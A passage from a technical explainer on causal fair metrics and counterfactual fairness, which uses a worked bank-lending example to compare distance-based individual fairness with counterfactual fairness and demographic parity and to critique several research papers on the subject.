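The semi-latent space solves both problems by describing each person with a mixture of observed and unobserved values. For a sensitive attribute, the coordinate is the observed value. For any other feature, it is the exogenous variable. If v_i is a person's i-th feature and u_i its exogenous variable, the map φ from features to the new coordinates q is

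q_i = v_i if feature i is sensitive, and q_i = u_i otherwise.

For an additive noise model, the way back is

v_i = q_i if feature i is sensitive, and v_i = f_i(direct causes of v_i) + q_i otherwise,

where f_i is the function in the feature's equation, and the calculation runs from causes to effects.

These coordinates make twins easy to find. Converting the man's features (1, 1, 1) into semi-latent coordinates (abduction) gives (1, 0, −2). Changing the gender coordinate to 0 (action) gives (0, 0, −2), and converting back to features (prediction) gives his twin.

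In the coin-flip model, the person (1, 1) has the semi-latent coordinates U₁ = 1 and V₂ = 1. The problematic twin has U₁ = 1 and V₂ = −1, which is a valid pair because V₂ can now take any of its values whatever U₁ is. Ehyaei and colleagues justify this with a second, "parent-free" model that has no arrows into the sensitive attributes. Each sensitive attribute takes its values with the same frequencies as before, but regardless of everything else. Every twin from the original model belongs to the population of this second model. If no sensitive attribute has causes, as in the example with gender, the semi-latent coordinates are the exogenous variables and the two models are the same.

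The larger space has a small drawback for a bank. To satisfy the Lipschitz condition everywhere, the bank's decision rule has to give an answer for combinations such as (1, −1) that no applicant will ever have.

The last step is to drop the sensitive coordinates and measure distance on the remaining ones. In the running example these are

u_E = E − G

u_I = I − G − 2E

and the simplest distance adds up the absolute differences in u_E and u_I.

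| Person | G, E, I | Difference in u_E | Difference in u_I | Causal fair distance from the man | Ordinary distance from the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| His twin | 0, 0, −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The man with u_E raised by 0.05 | 1, 1.05, 1.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| A woman with his education and income | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the cut-off of 0.1, the man now counts as similar to his twin and to a version of himself with slightly higher u_E. The woman with his education and income was previously identical to him but is now the least similar person in the table. The calculation doesn't establish whether it would be fair for a bank to treat her differently as a result.

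### Every causal fair metric has this form

Ehyaei and colleagues prove that every causal fair metric must be built this way, as a distance on the non-sensitive exogenous variables alone.

The proof needs only the twin condition and the triangle inequality. Write each person as (s, x), where s is the value of the sensitive attribute and x stands for all the non-sensitive exogenous variables. Two people are twins if they have the same x. Now take any two people, (s₁, x₁) and (s₂, x₂), and any value s₀ of the sensitive attribute. Going from one person to the other by way of their twins with the value s₀ cannot be shorter than going directly:

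d((s₁, x₁), (s₂, x₂)) ≤ d((s₁, x₁), (s₀, x₁)) + d((s₀, x₁), (s₀, x₂)) + d((s₀, x₂), (s₂, x₂)).

The outer two terms on the right are distances between twins, so they are zero. This leaves

d((s₁, x₁), (s₂, x₂)) ≤ d((s₀, x₁), (s₀, x₂)).

By the same argument, going from one s₀ twin to the other by way of the original pair gives the reverse inequality, so the two distances are equal. Since s₁ and s₂ do not appear on the right-hand side and s₀ was arbitrary, d depends only on x₁ and x₂. We can therefore write it as d_X(x₁, x₂), and by the continuity condition, d_X(x, x + δ) varies continuously with δ.

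The proof implies that once a bank has decided how to compare men with each other, the causal model determines every comparison between a man and a woman. For example, the woman with education 1 and income 1 has u_E = 1 and u_I = −1, so her male twin has education 1 + 1 = 2 and income 1 + 2 × 2 − 1 = 4. Her distance from the man must equal her twin's distance from him. Dwork and colleagues had thought comparisons between groups were much harder than comparisons within one, and this result reduces the harder problem to the easier one.

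It also makes those comparisons depend heavily on the model. Suppose the bank had set the direct effect of gender on income to 0.5 instead of 1. The man's u_I would be −1.5, and he and the woman would be 1.5 apart instead of 2. Distances between two men or between two women would not change, so checking distances only within each gender would not reveal the mistake.

In the 2024 paper, Ehyaei and colleagues add the converse, that any dissimilarity function on the non-sensitive exogenous variables that is continuous in the required sense gives a distance that meets both conditions. A designer can therefore choose d_X without checking twins.

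The theorem also needs the triangle inequality as a separate assumption. If we double the summed distance from the table whenever two people differ in gender, twins are still at distance zero and the distance still changes continuously. But the man is now 4 away from the woman and only 2 away from her male twin, so gender affects the comparison again. Only the triangle inequality rules this out, and Dwork and colleagues did not require it of their distances.

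The loophole is harmless for the Lipschitz condition. A bank must give the woman the same chance of a loan as her male twin, and his chance can differ from the man's by at most 2L, so hers can't differ from the man's by more than that. But the extra distance matters for standards that look only at people within a cut-off. If a woman's exogenous variables differ from a man's by 0.08 in total, doubling puts her 0.16 away from him, and a check limited to people within 0.1 of him would miss her.

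Distances of another common type replace the sum of absolute differences with a matrix. If a designer measures distance in the semi-latent space with an inner product, the causal fair metric becomes a Mahalanobis distance, which is a Euclidean distance with a matrix Σ that sets how much each coordinate counts:

d(v, v')² = (φ(v) − φ(v'))ᵀ Σ (φ(v) − φ(v')).

In the preprint, Σ deletes the sensitive coordinates. In the running example, it is a diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1 and 1 for gender, education and income. The man is at distance 0 from his twin and √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 from the woman. The preprint's formula omits the square on the left, so it gives the squared distance, which does not obey the triangle inequality. If three people differ only in u_E, with values 0, 1 and 2, the first and second are 1 apart, as are the second and third, but the first and third are 4 apart. The square root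 is needed to make the distance a pseudometric.

### Everyone within a given distance

Many uses of the metric need a set of similar people. Ehyaei and colleagues define the protected causal perturbation ball around a person v as everyone whose distance from v is at most some radius Δ. The name comes from research on adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes small changes (perturbations) to an input to fool a classifier.

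Since the distance ignores the sensitive attribute, anyone whose x is within Δ of the person's own belongs to the ball, whatever their gender. Sorting the members by gender splits the ball into one piece for each value of the attribute, and each piece surrounds the twin with that value. In symbols,

B_Δ(v) = ⋃ₛ {(s, x') : d_X(x, x') ≤ Δ}, where x stands for v's own exogenous variables.

The ball of radius 0.1 around the man contains men with education 1 + a and income 1 + 2a + b, where the absolute values of a and b add up to at most 0.1. On a chart of education against income, these men fill a slanted parallelogram with corners at (1.1, 1.2), (1, 0.9), (0.9, 0.8) and (1, 1.1). It slants because a higher u_E raises both education and income. The women in the ball fill a parallelogram of the same shape around his twin at (0, −2). The ordinary distance gives a diamond around (1, 1) for both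 genders. This diamond includes the woman with his education and income, but his twin lies far outside it.

The man's ball and his twin's ball are the same set. As the radius shrinks to zero, each piece of this set shrinks to one of the twins. This is one of the results that require the distance to be zero only between twins.

The two pieces have the same shape because gender only shifts the other variables in this model. If a unit of education raised men's income by two units and women's by only one, the women's parallelogram would slant less. The same small differences in the exogenous variables would then look different in men's and women's records.

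Other categorical features complicate this. In the versions from the recourse paper and from Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, the ball splits neatly into pieces around the twins only if the radius is small enough. Suppose the bank also records occupation, with a distance of 1 between any two occupations, and combines distances as the square root of the sum of squares. A ball with a radius below 1 contains only people with the same occupation. A ball of radius 1.25 also includes people with other occupations, but only if the distance in their continuous features is at most √(1.25² − 1²) = 0.75.

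### Choosing the weights

The two conditions fix who is at distance zero from whom. They say very little about how far apart everybody else is. In the running example, a bank could use any distance of the form

d = a × (absolute difference in u_E) + b × (absolute difference in u_I)

with positive weights a and b. All of these are causal fair metrics, but they disagree about who is similar to the man.

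| Weights a and b | His twin | The man with u_E raised by 0.05 | The man with u_I raised by 0.08 | The woman with his education and income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 3 |
| 0.04 and 0.04 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.0032 | 0.08 |

With equal weights of 1, both slightly altered versions of the man fall within the cut-off of 0.1. Tripling the weight on u_E moves one beyond the cut-off, and doubling the weight on u_I does the same to the other. With weights of 0.04, even the woman counts as similar to him. His twin stays at distance zero throughout, so checking that twins are at distance zero doesn't show whether the weights are sensible.

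Shrinking both weights by the same factor has the same effect as raising the cut-off or lowering the Lipschitz constant L. At L = 1 and weights of 1, the man and the woman are 2 apart, so the bank may approve one and reject the other with certainty. At weights of 0.04, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.08. The overall scale of the weights therefore sets how strict the standard is, while their ratio determines which differences matter more.

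A regulator that considers u_E irrelevant to a loan might set its weight a to 0. Two men with the same u_I would then be at distance zero however much their schooling differed. The stricter wording in the preprint forbids this because the two men are not twins, but the 2024 definition allows it.

The conditions do not require a bank to compare u_E and u_I separately. The bank could replace every woman by her male twin, much as Plečko and Meinshausen's software rewrites women's records as men's, and then use the ordinary distance on education and income. The result is a causal fair metric, because it puts twins at distance zero and changes continuously. But if the man's u_E rises by 0.05, this metric puts him 0.15 from where he started, exactly as the ordinary distance does. Ehyaei and colleagues use that 0.15 to argue that ordinary distances handle causal links badly. Their definition rules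 out the ordinary distance because it separates twins, but it still allows a metric that gives 0.15. To reduce the distance to 0.05, a designer must also choose to give u_E and u_I equal weight.

This isn't obviously the right choice. Suppose two other men both have education 2, but one has an income of 3 and the other an income of 1. By the ordinary distance, the man earning 3 is 3 away from the first man, and the man earning 1 is 1 away. With equal weights on u_E and u_I, the order reverses. The man earning 3 has the same u_I as the first man, −2, and differs only in u_E, so he is 1 away. The man earning 1 has u_I = 1 − 1 − 4 = −4, because he earns much less than his schooling would predict, so he is 1 + 2 = 3 away. All three are men, so gender plays no part in the difference between the two orderings. An employer looking for talent might prefer the second ordering. A lender who mainly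 wants to know whether people can repay would probably think that two men with the same income are more alike.

Units raise a similar problem. In the example, u_E and u_I both have a standard deviation of 1, so equal weights look natural. With real data, education might be in years and income in dollars, and equal weights would count a year the same as a dollar, which nobody would want. People often divide each variable by its standard deviation, but that is a judgement that a typical difference in schooling matters as much as a typical difference in earnings. The 2024 paper also assumes, for simplicity, that a given difference counts the same everywhere on the scale. A lender might disagree, since an extra unit of income can matter more to someone who can barely make the repayments.

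Westen's complaint about equality therefore applies here on a smaller scale. The causal model can show which people are the same apart from gender, but measuring how different the others are requires values from outside the model. The preprint assumes that experts in the field will supply a distance for each exogenous variable, while the 2024 paper requires only "some norm". Another option is to have people label pairs of applicants as similar or different, then fit a distance to their labels.

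Experts may find it hard to weight something as abstract as u_E, but the equations can translate it into changes in a person's education and income. One more unit of u_E means one more unit of education and the two units of income that follow from it, while one more unit of u_I means one more unit of income alone. The bank can describe both changes to a loan officer and ask how much more the first should matter. If the officer says "three times as much", the weights are 3 and 1.

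## What the distance shares with counterfactual fairness, and where they differ

Counterfactual fairness compares a person only with their counterfactual twins. The Lipschitz condition under a causal fair metric also limits how differently a bank may treat people who are close under the metric but not twins, so it is stricter. How much stricter depends on whether the bank gives probabilities of approval or yes-or-no decisions.

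### The original definition

Kusner and colleagues write A for the sensitive attributes, X for the other observed features, U for the exogenous variables and Ŷ for the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

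On both sides, the modeller infers U from the person's actual record, then keeps the actual attribute on the left and changes it on the right.

Kusner and colleagues show in their first lemma that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A, because changing A does not change its inputs. A variable is a descendant of A if A affects it, directly or through other variables. Exogenous variables are non-descendants, so a predictor may use them. It may also use descendants if their overall dependence on A cancels out, although Kusner and colleagues say this will not happen in general.

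Their training procedure, FairLearning, follows from the lemma.

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of U from the distribution that the causal model gives for someone with their features and attribute.
2. Replace the person's record with one copy for each draw, keeping the recorded outcome.
3. Fit an ordinary model that predicts the outcome from U and the observed non-descendants.
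4. For a new person, average the fitted model's predictions over their possible values of U.

The procedure uses the recorded outcomes as its target even though they may reflect discrimination, but it can learn only the part of them that is predictable from U and the non-descendants.

In the paper's best-known example, an insurer predicts accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Charging more for red cars would therefore penalise them for a harmless taste. In symbols, the preference for red cars is X = αA + βU and the accident rate is Y = γU, where U is aggressiveness. A regression of Y on X alone gives a prediction proportional to X, which changes when A changes. A regression on both X and A gives

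Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU,

so adding race to the inputs removes its effect. This works because race has no effect on accidents in the model. In the paper's second example, race affects where people live, and where they live affects how often the police arrest them. There the same regression gives a prediction that still depends on race.

Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, entrance exam scores (LSAT) and earlier grades (GPA). They believed that race and sex affected both LSAT and GPA, which left no observed non-descendants of race and sex to use as predictors. They therefore built two fair models. In one, they postulated a hidden variable, knowledge, that is independent of race and sex and affects LSAT, GPA and first-year grades. In the other, they assumed additive noise, predicted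 LSAT and GPA from race and sex, and used the residuals to predict first-year grades.

| Model | What it uses | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair, additive noise | What race and sex do not predict in LSAT and GPA | 0.918 |
| Fair, hidden knowledge | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors are about 5 and 6 per cent larger than the full model's. Kusner and colleagues tested whether the other two models were unfair by assuming the knowledge model was true and using it to generate data for students with their actual and altered race or sex. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, though the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted effects of sex on the marks were small. The experiment shows how much accuracy the fair models lose on real grades,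 but its fairness results hold only if the assumed causal model is right. Kusner and colleagues defend this approach as normal practice in causal inference, where researchers usually test methods on data that fit their assumptions.

### What each standard implies about the other

Kusner and colleagues wrote that if a prediction depends only on a set of variables W, one can define individual fairness as treating two people with the same W equally, and choose W so that the result is also counterfactually fair. A causal fair metric uses the non-sensitive exogenous variables as W and adds a rule for people whose values of W are close.

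In one direction, the link follows directly from the twin condition. Let h(v) be the outcome, or the probabilities of the outcomes, for person v, and let v̈ be one of their twins. Under a causal fair metric the Lipschitz condition gives

D(h(v), h(v̈)) ≤ L × d(v, v̈) = L × 0 = 0,

so every Lipschitz rule is counterfactually fair, as Ehyaei and colleagues note in their paper on causal adversarial perturbations. The version of individual fairness with a cut-off gives slightly less. Twins are always within the cut-off, but their outcomes then only have to be within ε of each other.

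For the other direction, we again describe a person by the sensitive attribute s and the non-sensitive exogenous variables x. If a predictor h gives all twins the same result, then h(s, x) does not change with s and can be written as g(x). The distance also depends only on x. But counterfactual fairness does not restrict how g changes with x, so g can jump. In the counterexample of Ehyaei and colleagues, the sensitive attribute affects nothing, and a classifier accepts people when the sum of two other features exceeds 5. It is counterfactually fair, but it accepts a person with a total of 5.001 and rejects one with 4.999.

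*Counterfactual Situation Testing* reports a similar gap. It looks for discrimination by comparing decisions about people near a complainant with decisions about people near the complainant's twin. It proves that counterfactual fairness neither implies nor follows from the absence of this kind of discrimination.

Any rule that gives definite yes-or-no answers has such jumps, unless it gives everybody the same answer or the possible values of x fall into separate pieces. A rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 10 can't give different answers to two people less than 0.1 apart. The man is 2 away from the woman with his education and income, so we can go from his exogenous values to hers in 21 equal steps of about 0.095. The answer can't change at any step, so they must get the same answer. A larger L only requires more steps. The same argument works for any two people connected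 by a continuous path, because the distance between neighboring points on the path shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller. If x includes a variable like occupation, with a distance of 1 between any two occupations, no continuous path connects people in different occupations, and a rule with L ≥ 1 could approve all nurses and reject all teachers.

A lender with a strict cut-off on a continuous score can be counterfactually fair but cannot satisfy the Lipschitz condition. It would have to randomise its decisions or accept some violations near the cut-off.

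### Two scores for the man and his twin

Suppose the bank ranks applicants by E + I, education plus income. Substituting the equations of the example gives

E + I = 4G + 3u_E + u_I.

The man scores 2 and his twin scores −2. Every man scores 4 higher than his twin, and because the twins are at distance zero, no value of L permits this gap.

Subtracting 4 from every man's score gives E + I − 4G = 3u_E + u_I. The man and his twin now both score −2. To find the Lipschitz constant, take two people who differ by Δu_E and Δu_I. Their scores differ by

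|3Δu_E + Δu_I| ≤ 3(|Δu_E| + |Δu_I|),

so L = 3 is enough under the distance with equal weights. A smaller constant is not, because raising u_E alone by 0.05 raises the score by 0.15. If the distance gives u_E three times the weight of u_I, the constant falls to 1.

FairLearning would rank the applicants in the same order. If half of them are men, the bank's best prediction of E + I from u_E and u_I is 3u_E + u_I + 2.

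This score uses education and income, both of which gender affects. Ehyaei and colleagues seem to rule that out. For linear models, they prove that a classifier is counterfactually fair only if its weights cancel the total effect of the sensitive attribute. In the example, one unit of G adds 1 to education and 3 to income, so the condition on the weights is

w_G + w_E + 3w_I = 0.

They then explain that such a classifier "relies solely on a subset of variables that are non-descendants" of the attribute. The weights −4, 1 and 1 satisfy the equation, since −4 + 1 + 3 = 0, but two of the three features are descendants. The equation is right, but the explanation is correct only if "variables" includes exogenous variables as well as the features in an applicant's record, since the score equals 3u_E + u_I. The red-car regression also uses a descendant whose dependence on race cancels.

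A bank that took the explanation literally would have to discard both education and income. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* applies a similar restriction in its check of counterfactual fairness, which uses only the features that the attribute does not affect. In the example, the check would compare the man with somebody known only to be a woman. The average woman scores 0 on E + I − 4G and he scores −2, so the score could fail the check even though it treats every pair of twins alike.

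If the bank may not use gender, then w_G = 0 and the equation gives w_E = −3w_I. The only fair linear scores are then multiples of 3E − I, which equals u_E − u_I, so the bank would have to penalise either income or education.

| Rule | In terms of G, u_E and u_I | The man | His twin | The woman with his education and income | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E + I | 4G + 3u_E + u_I | 2 | −2 | 2 | None |
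| E + I − 4G | 3u_E + u_I | −2 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3E − I | u_E − u_I | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Approve if E + I − 4G ≥ 0 | 3u_E + u_I ≥ 0 | No | No | Yes | None |

The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the counterfactual version of individual fairness a special case of the Lipschitz condition. But it defines the counterpart as a person identical in every non-sensitive characteristic. For the man, that is the woman with his education and income, which reverses the verdicts on the first two scores. E + I passes because it gives both of them 2, and E + I − 4G fails because it gives them −2 and 2.

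### When a person has several possible twins

In the example everyone has exactly one twin, because subtraction recovers u_E and u_I. When Ehyaei and colleagues restate counterfactual fairness as equal outputs for all of a person's twins, they assume that the person's record always determines the exogenous variables. Kusner and colleagues compare probabilities instead, so their definition also covers cases where it does not.

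Suppose the bank also records home ownership, and the causal model gives everyone a value u_H drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Men own a home if u_H is above 0.3, and women if it is above 0.5. A man who owns a home could have any u_H from 0.3 to 1. A woman would own a home in 5/7 of that range, so his twin owns a home with probability 0.71 and doesn't with probability 0.29.

A prediction based on u_H would be counterfactually fair, but the bank can't observe u_H, so FairLearning reports the average prediction over its possible values. If the prediction is u_H itself, the man gets 0.65, a woman who owns a home gets 0.75 and a woman who doesn't gets 0.25. Neither of his possible twins would get 0.65, and their probability-weighted average score is 0.61. The reported score, which the bank would act on, is therefore not counterfactually fair.

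It is also unclear what the distance should be. If all possible twins are at distance zero, the man is at distance zero from both women who own homes and women who don't. By the triangle inequality, these women are then at distance zero from each other, so home ownership no longer affects the distance.

Another option is to compare the ranges of possible u_H by the average distance the values in one range would have to move to turn it into the other. The man is then 0.1 away from a woman who owns a home and 0.4 away from one who doesn't. This keeps the information in home ownership but doesn't satisfy the twin condition, so the Lipschitz condition no longer guarantees equal treatment of twins.

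Another option is to carry over to the twin only some of what makes a person different. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) keeps a variable V that the modeller can recover exactly and randomly redraws the rest, which could include a distracting neighbour who affects a pupil's homework. Counterfactual fairness then requires demographic parity among people who have the same V. If V is u_E in the bank example, the man's twin still has education 0, but her income averages 0 instead of being fixed at −2. That seems right if his low income was bad luck, but wrong if it reflects something lasting about him, such as his choice of career.

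Probabilities also matter when the bank itself randomises. Kusner and colleagues considered requiring a person and their twin to get the same prediction with certainty, but chose to require only equal probabilities, partly because it was unclear whether separate random draws would be unfair. The Lipschitz condition also compares probabilities, so both standards let a bank draw separate lots for a man and his twin if their chances are equal.

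### The same record, different scores

The score E + I − 4G is −2 for the man and 2 for the woman with the same education and income. The distance does not require this gap, since 3E − I gives both the same score. But the equation for the weights shows that a linear score that rises with both education and income can treat twins alike only if it subtracts points from men's scores. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that the sensitive attribute will usually appear to affect a counterfactually fair prediction when one compares people with the same features, because people with the same features and different attributes have different exogenous variables.

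Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, defends such gaps. Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, was answering the objection that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat an exceptional law-school applicant as average if the applicant had a disability that, on average, halves the time people can study. Silva replies that a predictor can use the scores an applicant would have had both with and without the disability. Suppose two applicants have the same actual score and only one has the disability. Without the disability, that applicant would have scored at least as high as the other, and so gets at least as high a prediction.

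The arithmetic is the same for the bank. The woman has E + I = 2 and would have had 6 as a man, so her average is 4. The man also has 2 but would have had −2 as a woman, so his average is 0. Subtracting 2 from each average gives their scores under E + I − 4G.

The main argument against the gap is that borrowers repay out of the income they have. If the woman's income is 1, she has to repay from that, whatever her talent for earning, and if customers avoid businesses run by women, her risk may even be higher than the man's. Silva acknowledges this and asks whether lending to somebody in that position helps them. He suggests that lenders could screen out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction and rank the others with the fair one, and that governments or charities could share the cost of failures. These are reasonable policies, but by suggesting them he implicitly concedes that the fair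 score does not measure risk.

The gap also depends on whether the causal model is right. If the direct effect of being a man on income is 0.5 instead of 1, the correct adjustment is 3.5, so subtracting 4 leaves every man half a point below his twin. The man could also object if he benefited less than other men, because the score deducts the same amount from each of them.

There is also a legal problem in the United States, because this score uses sex openly and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants on the basis of sex. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) argues that American courts already reason counterfactually. It cites the "but-for" test of causation in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) and *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that a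 racial disparity was not enough and asked for evidence that "racial considerations played a part".

That does not necessarily help the bank, because the answer depends on what else changes along with a person's sex. If a court imagines changing the man's recorded sex but leaving his education and income alone, he would have scored 2 instead of −2, and he has a case. If it also lets his education and income change as the causal model predicts, he would still have scored −2. The 1996 appeals court ruling referred to a world where "everything else had been the same", which seems closer to the first comparison. The bank could avoid the problem by leaving sex out of the score, but then the score would again be 3E − I.

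### When demographic parity follows

A predictor that treats twins alike can still approve more men than women. It is guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity if, in addition, the bank can recover the exogenous variables exactly and these variables are independent of the sensitive attribute. The prediction is then g(x), which has the same distribution among men and women because x does. In the example, E + I − 4G has mean 0 and standard deviation √10 ≈ 3.2 in both groups, whereas E + I has mean 4 among men and 0 among women.

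Dwork and colleagues offer a more general way to see this. They bound the difference in approval rates between two groups by the earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the members of one group to make their distribution match the other's. The proof is short. Pair each man with a woman so that the women in the pairs have the same distribution as women in general, and write p for the chance of approval. Then

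|average p of men − average p of women| ≤ average of |p(man) − p(woman)| over the pairs ≤ L × average distance within the pairs.

Under the ordinary distance, the best pairing in the example matches each man with his twin, at a distance of 4. With L = 1, this places no limit on the difference in approval rates. Under a causal fair metric, the distance between the same pairs is 0, so the approval rates must be equal whatever L is.

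For groups that are far apart, Dwork and colleagues also considered changing the distances between the groups while leaving those within each group alone, so that the strongest members of one group would count as similar to the strongest members of the other. In the example, replacing every woman with her male twin and then using the ordinary distance does this. The causal model gives a reason for the change that a bank seeking only equal approval rates would not have.

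Independence can easily fail. Suppose women expect the bank to reject them, so only the more talented apply, and u_E is on average 0.5 higher among female applicants than male ones. The score E + I − 4G is still the same for twins, but it averages 1.5 among women and 0 among men. If the distributions otherwise match, the earthmover distance is 0.5, and with L = 1 the approval rates could differ by up to 0.5. Independence can also fail when the sensitive attribute has causes in the model, such as the mother's race. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) also notes that counterfactual fairness does not necessarily bring fairness between groups.

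The link also fails when the regulator accepts some effects as fair. For example, if the regulator accepts the effect of gender on education, a score may use education unadjusted, even though men have one more unit of it on average.

### Whether the two standards are equivalent

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claim that the link between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity runs in both directions. They prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the exogenous variables are independent of the sensitive attribute. They also prove that any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be converted into a counterfactually fair one. Their construction declares the original predictor's output to be the exogenous variable. The new predictor returns that variable unchanged, so it does not depend on the attribute.

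The bank example shows the flaw in the second proof. Suppose u_E and u_I both follow the same bell curve, and the bank scores men by u_E and women by u_I. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds, but the man scores 0 and his twin scores −2. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would replace the causal model with one in which the man's counterpart is any woman who also scores 0. The bank's treatment of applicants would not change. They acknowledge assuming that they can build a causal model of their choice, and they cite an earlier proof that demographic parity is not enough when the model is given. That assumption undermines most of the claim, because a causal model is meant to determine who a person's twin is.

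Silva accepts the first result in the simple case, where nothing confounds the attribute and all its effects count as unfair, but rejects the second. His counterexample uses a single feature, standardised within each group so that a person's score is the number of standard deviations above or below their own group's average. This satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is also counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's score and the score they would have had in the other group. If the feature follows a bell curve, someone who scores 1.5 would score 1.5ρ on average in the other group, with a variance of 1 − ρ². The predictor is counterfactually fair if ρ = 1, because the two scores are then equal, but not if ρ = 0.5, because the score in the other group then averages 0.75. Surveys and experiments can't measure ρ, because nobody observes the same person in both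 groups.

An equation such as E = G + u_E assumes that ρ is 1, because a man and his twin share u_E. The causal fair metric in the example relies on the same assumption. Silva concludes that demographic parity can imply counterfactual fairness, but only under strong causal assumptions of this kind.

Rosenblatt and Witter still have a practical point. One of their simple benchmark methods takes an unfair score, subtracts each group's average, divides by the group's standard deviation, and puts everyone back on a common scale. Applied to E + I, it ranks applicants exactly as E + I − 4G does, without using the causal equations. In their experiments, two of these simple methods beat three methods designed for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva disputes how they implemented those three methods. For example, they replaced the version that uses only observed non-descendants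 with one that uses every feature except the sensitive attributes. But when all the equations are linear with additive noise and the attribute is independent of the exogenous variables, subtracting group averages from a linear score gives twins equal scores, so a bank that trusts those assumptions doesn't need a more elaborate method.

Anthis and Veitch suggest that each side's account is incomplete, because counterfactual fairness matches different group standards depending on how the data arose. Besides demographic parity, they consider equalized odds, which requires equal prediction rates across groups among people with the same actual outcome, and calibration, which requires equal outcome rates across groups among people with the same prediction. They simulated a protected attribute in a well-known income dataset, introduced three kinds of bias, and measured the differences between groups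 under a counterfactually fair predictor.

| How the bias arises | Difference in demographic parity | Difference in equalized odds | Difference in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute affects how outcomes are recorded | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| The attribute and the outcome affect who is in the data | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| The attribute and the other features affect who is in the data | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

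In each case one difference is close to zero, as their theorem predicts. Loans are their example of the last case, since a bank may have data only on people who came to it because of their finances and protected attribute. For such a bank, calibration would be the better group-level check.

These equivalences run in both directions, but they assume that no causal effects cancel exactly. The bank that scores men by u_E and women by u_I violates this assumption, because gender changes individual scores while leaving their overall distribution the same. Such cancellation would be rare in nature, but it is much less rare in a system trained to equalise approval rates, because the training favours it. Where the independence assumption holds, unequal score distributions therefore show that a predictor is not counterfactually fair, but equal ones are weak evidence that it is. Some later work misses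 this distinction. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), for example, cites Rosenblatt and Witter as having shown that the two standards are equivalent.

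## Estimating the distance when the causal model is unknown

The bank in the example was given its equations, but a real bank has only records of past applicants, perhaps a few experiments, and at best a rough idea of which variables affect which. Ehyaei and colleagues show that such data cannot determine a causal fair metric in general, because two causal models can match on everything anyone could observe and still give the same person different twins.

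### Same data, different twins

Their example, adapted from a textbook, has three features and two models, A and B. U₁ and U₂ are fair coin flips that come up 0 or 1, and U₃ takes each whole number from 0 to N with equal probability. (The preprint says only that U₃ is uniform, but a continuous U₃ would almost never be exactly 0, which the example needs.) Both models have

V₁ = U₁

V₂ = V₁ × (1 − U₂)

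If V₁ ≠ V₂, both models set V₃ = V₁ when U₃ > 0 and V₃ = V₂ when U₃ = 0. If V₁ = V₂, model A sets V₃ = U₃ and model B sets V₃ = N − U₃.

Let V₁ be the sensitive attribute, and take the person (1, 0, 0). Since V₂ is 0 although V₁ is 1, U₂ must be 1. V₁ and V₂ differ and V₃ took the value of V₂, so U₃ must be 0. Changing V₁ to 0 gives V₂ = 0. V₁ and V₂ are now equal, so V₃ becomes 0 in model A and N in model B. The twin is therefore (0, 0, 0) in model A and (0, 0, N) in model B.

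No dataset can show which of the two models is right. If U₃ is spread evenly from 0 to N, so is N − U₃, and the models are otherwise identical. Experiments that set V₁ or V₂ to any value would also give the same frequencies under both models. Only seeing the same person with both values of V₁ would show which model is right, as with Silva's ρ.

The example does not quite meet the metric's requirement that features determine the exogenous variables, because everyone with V₁ = 0 has V₂ = 0 whatever their U₂. The bank's model does meet it, and the same argument works there. Suppose the income equation for women is I = 2E − u_I instead of I = 2E + u_I, and nothing else changes. Because u_I follows a bell curve centred on zero, women's incomes have the same distribution as before at every level of education. The man with education 1 and income 1 still has u_E = 0 and u_I = −2, but his twin now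 has an income of 2 instead of −2. A woman with education 0 and income −2 was at distance 0 from him and is now at distance 4.

Under the altered equation, whatever lowers a man's income raises a woman's by the same amount. This is hard to believe for everything in u_I, but more plausible for a single trait such as assertiveness, which an employer might reward in men and punish in women.

Ehyaei and colleagues conclude that if the sensitive attribute affects any other feature, estimating the metric requires the true structural equations, "irrespective of data quantity or type". This conclusion is too strong. The example shows that no method can always recover the right distance from observations, experiments and a causal graph without assuming something about the form of the equations. It does not rule out learning the equations from data once their general form is assumed, and it does not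 apply to judgements about distance, which the preprint later uses as data.

### Assumptions that leave only one twin

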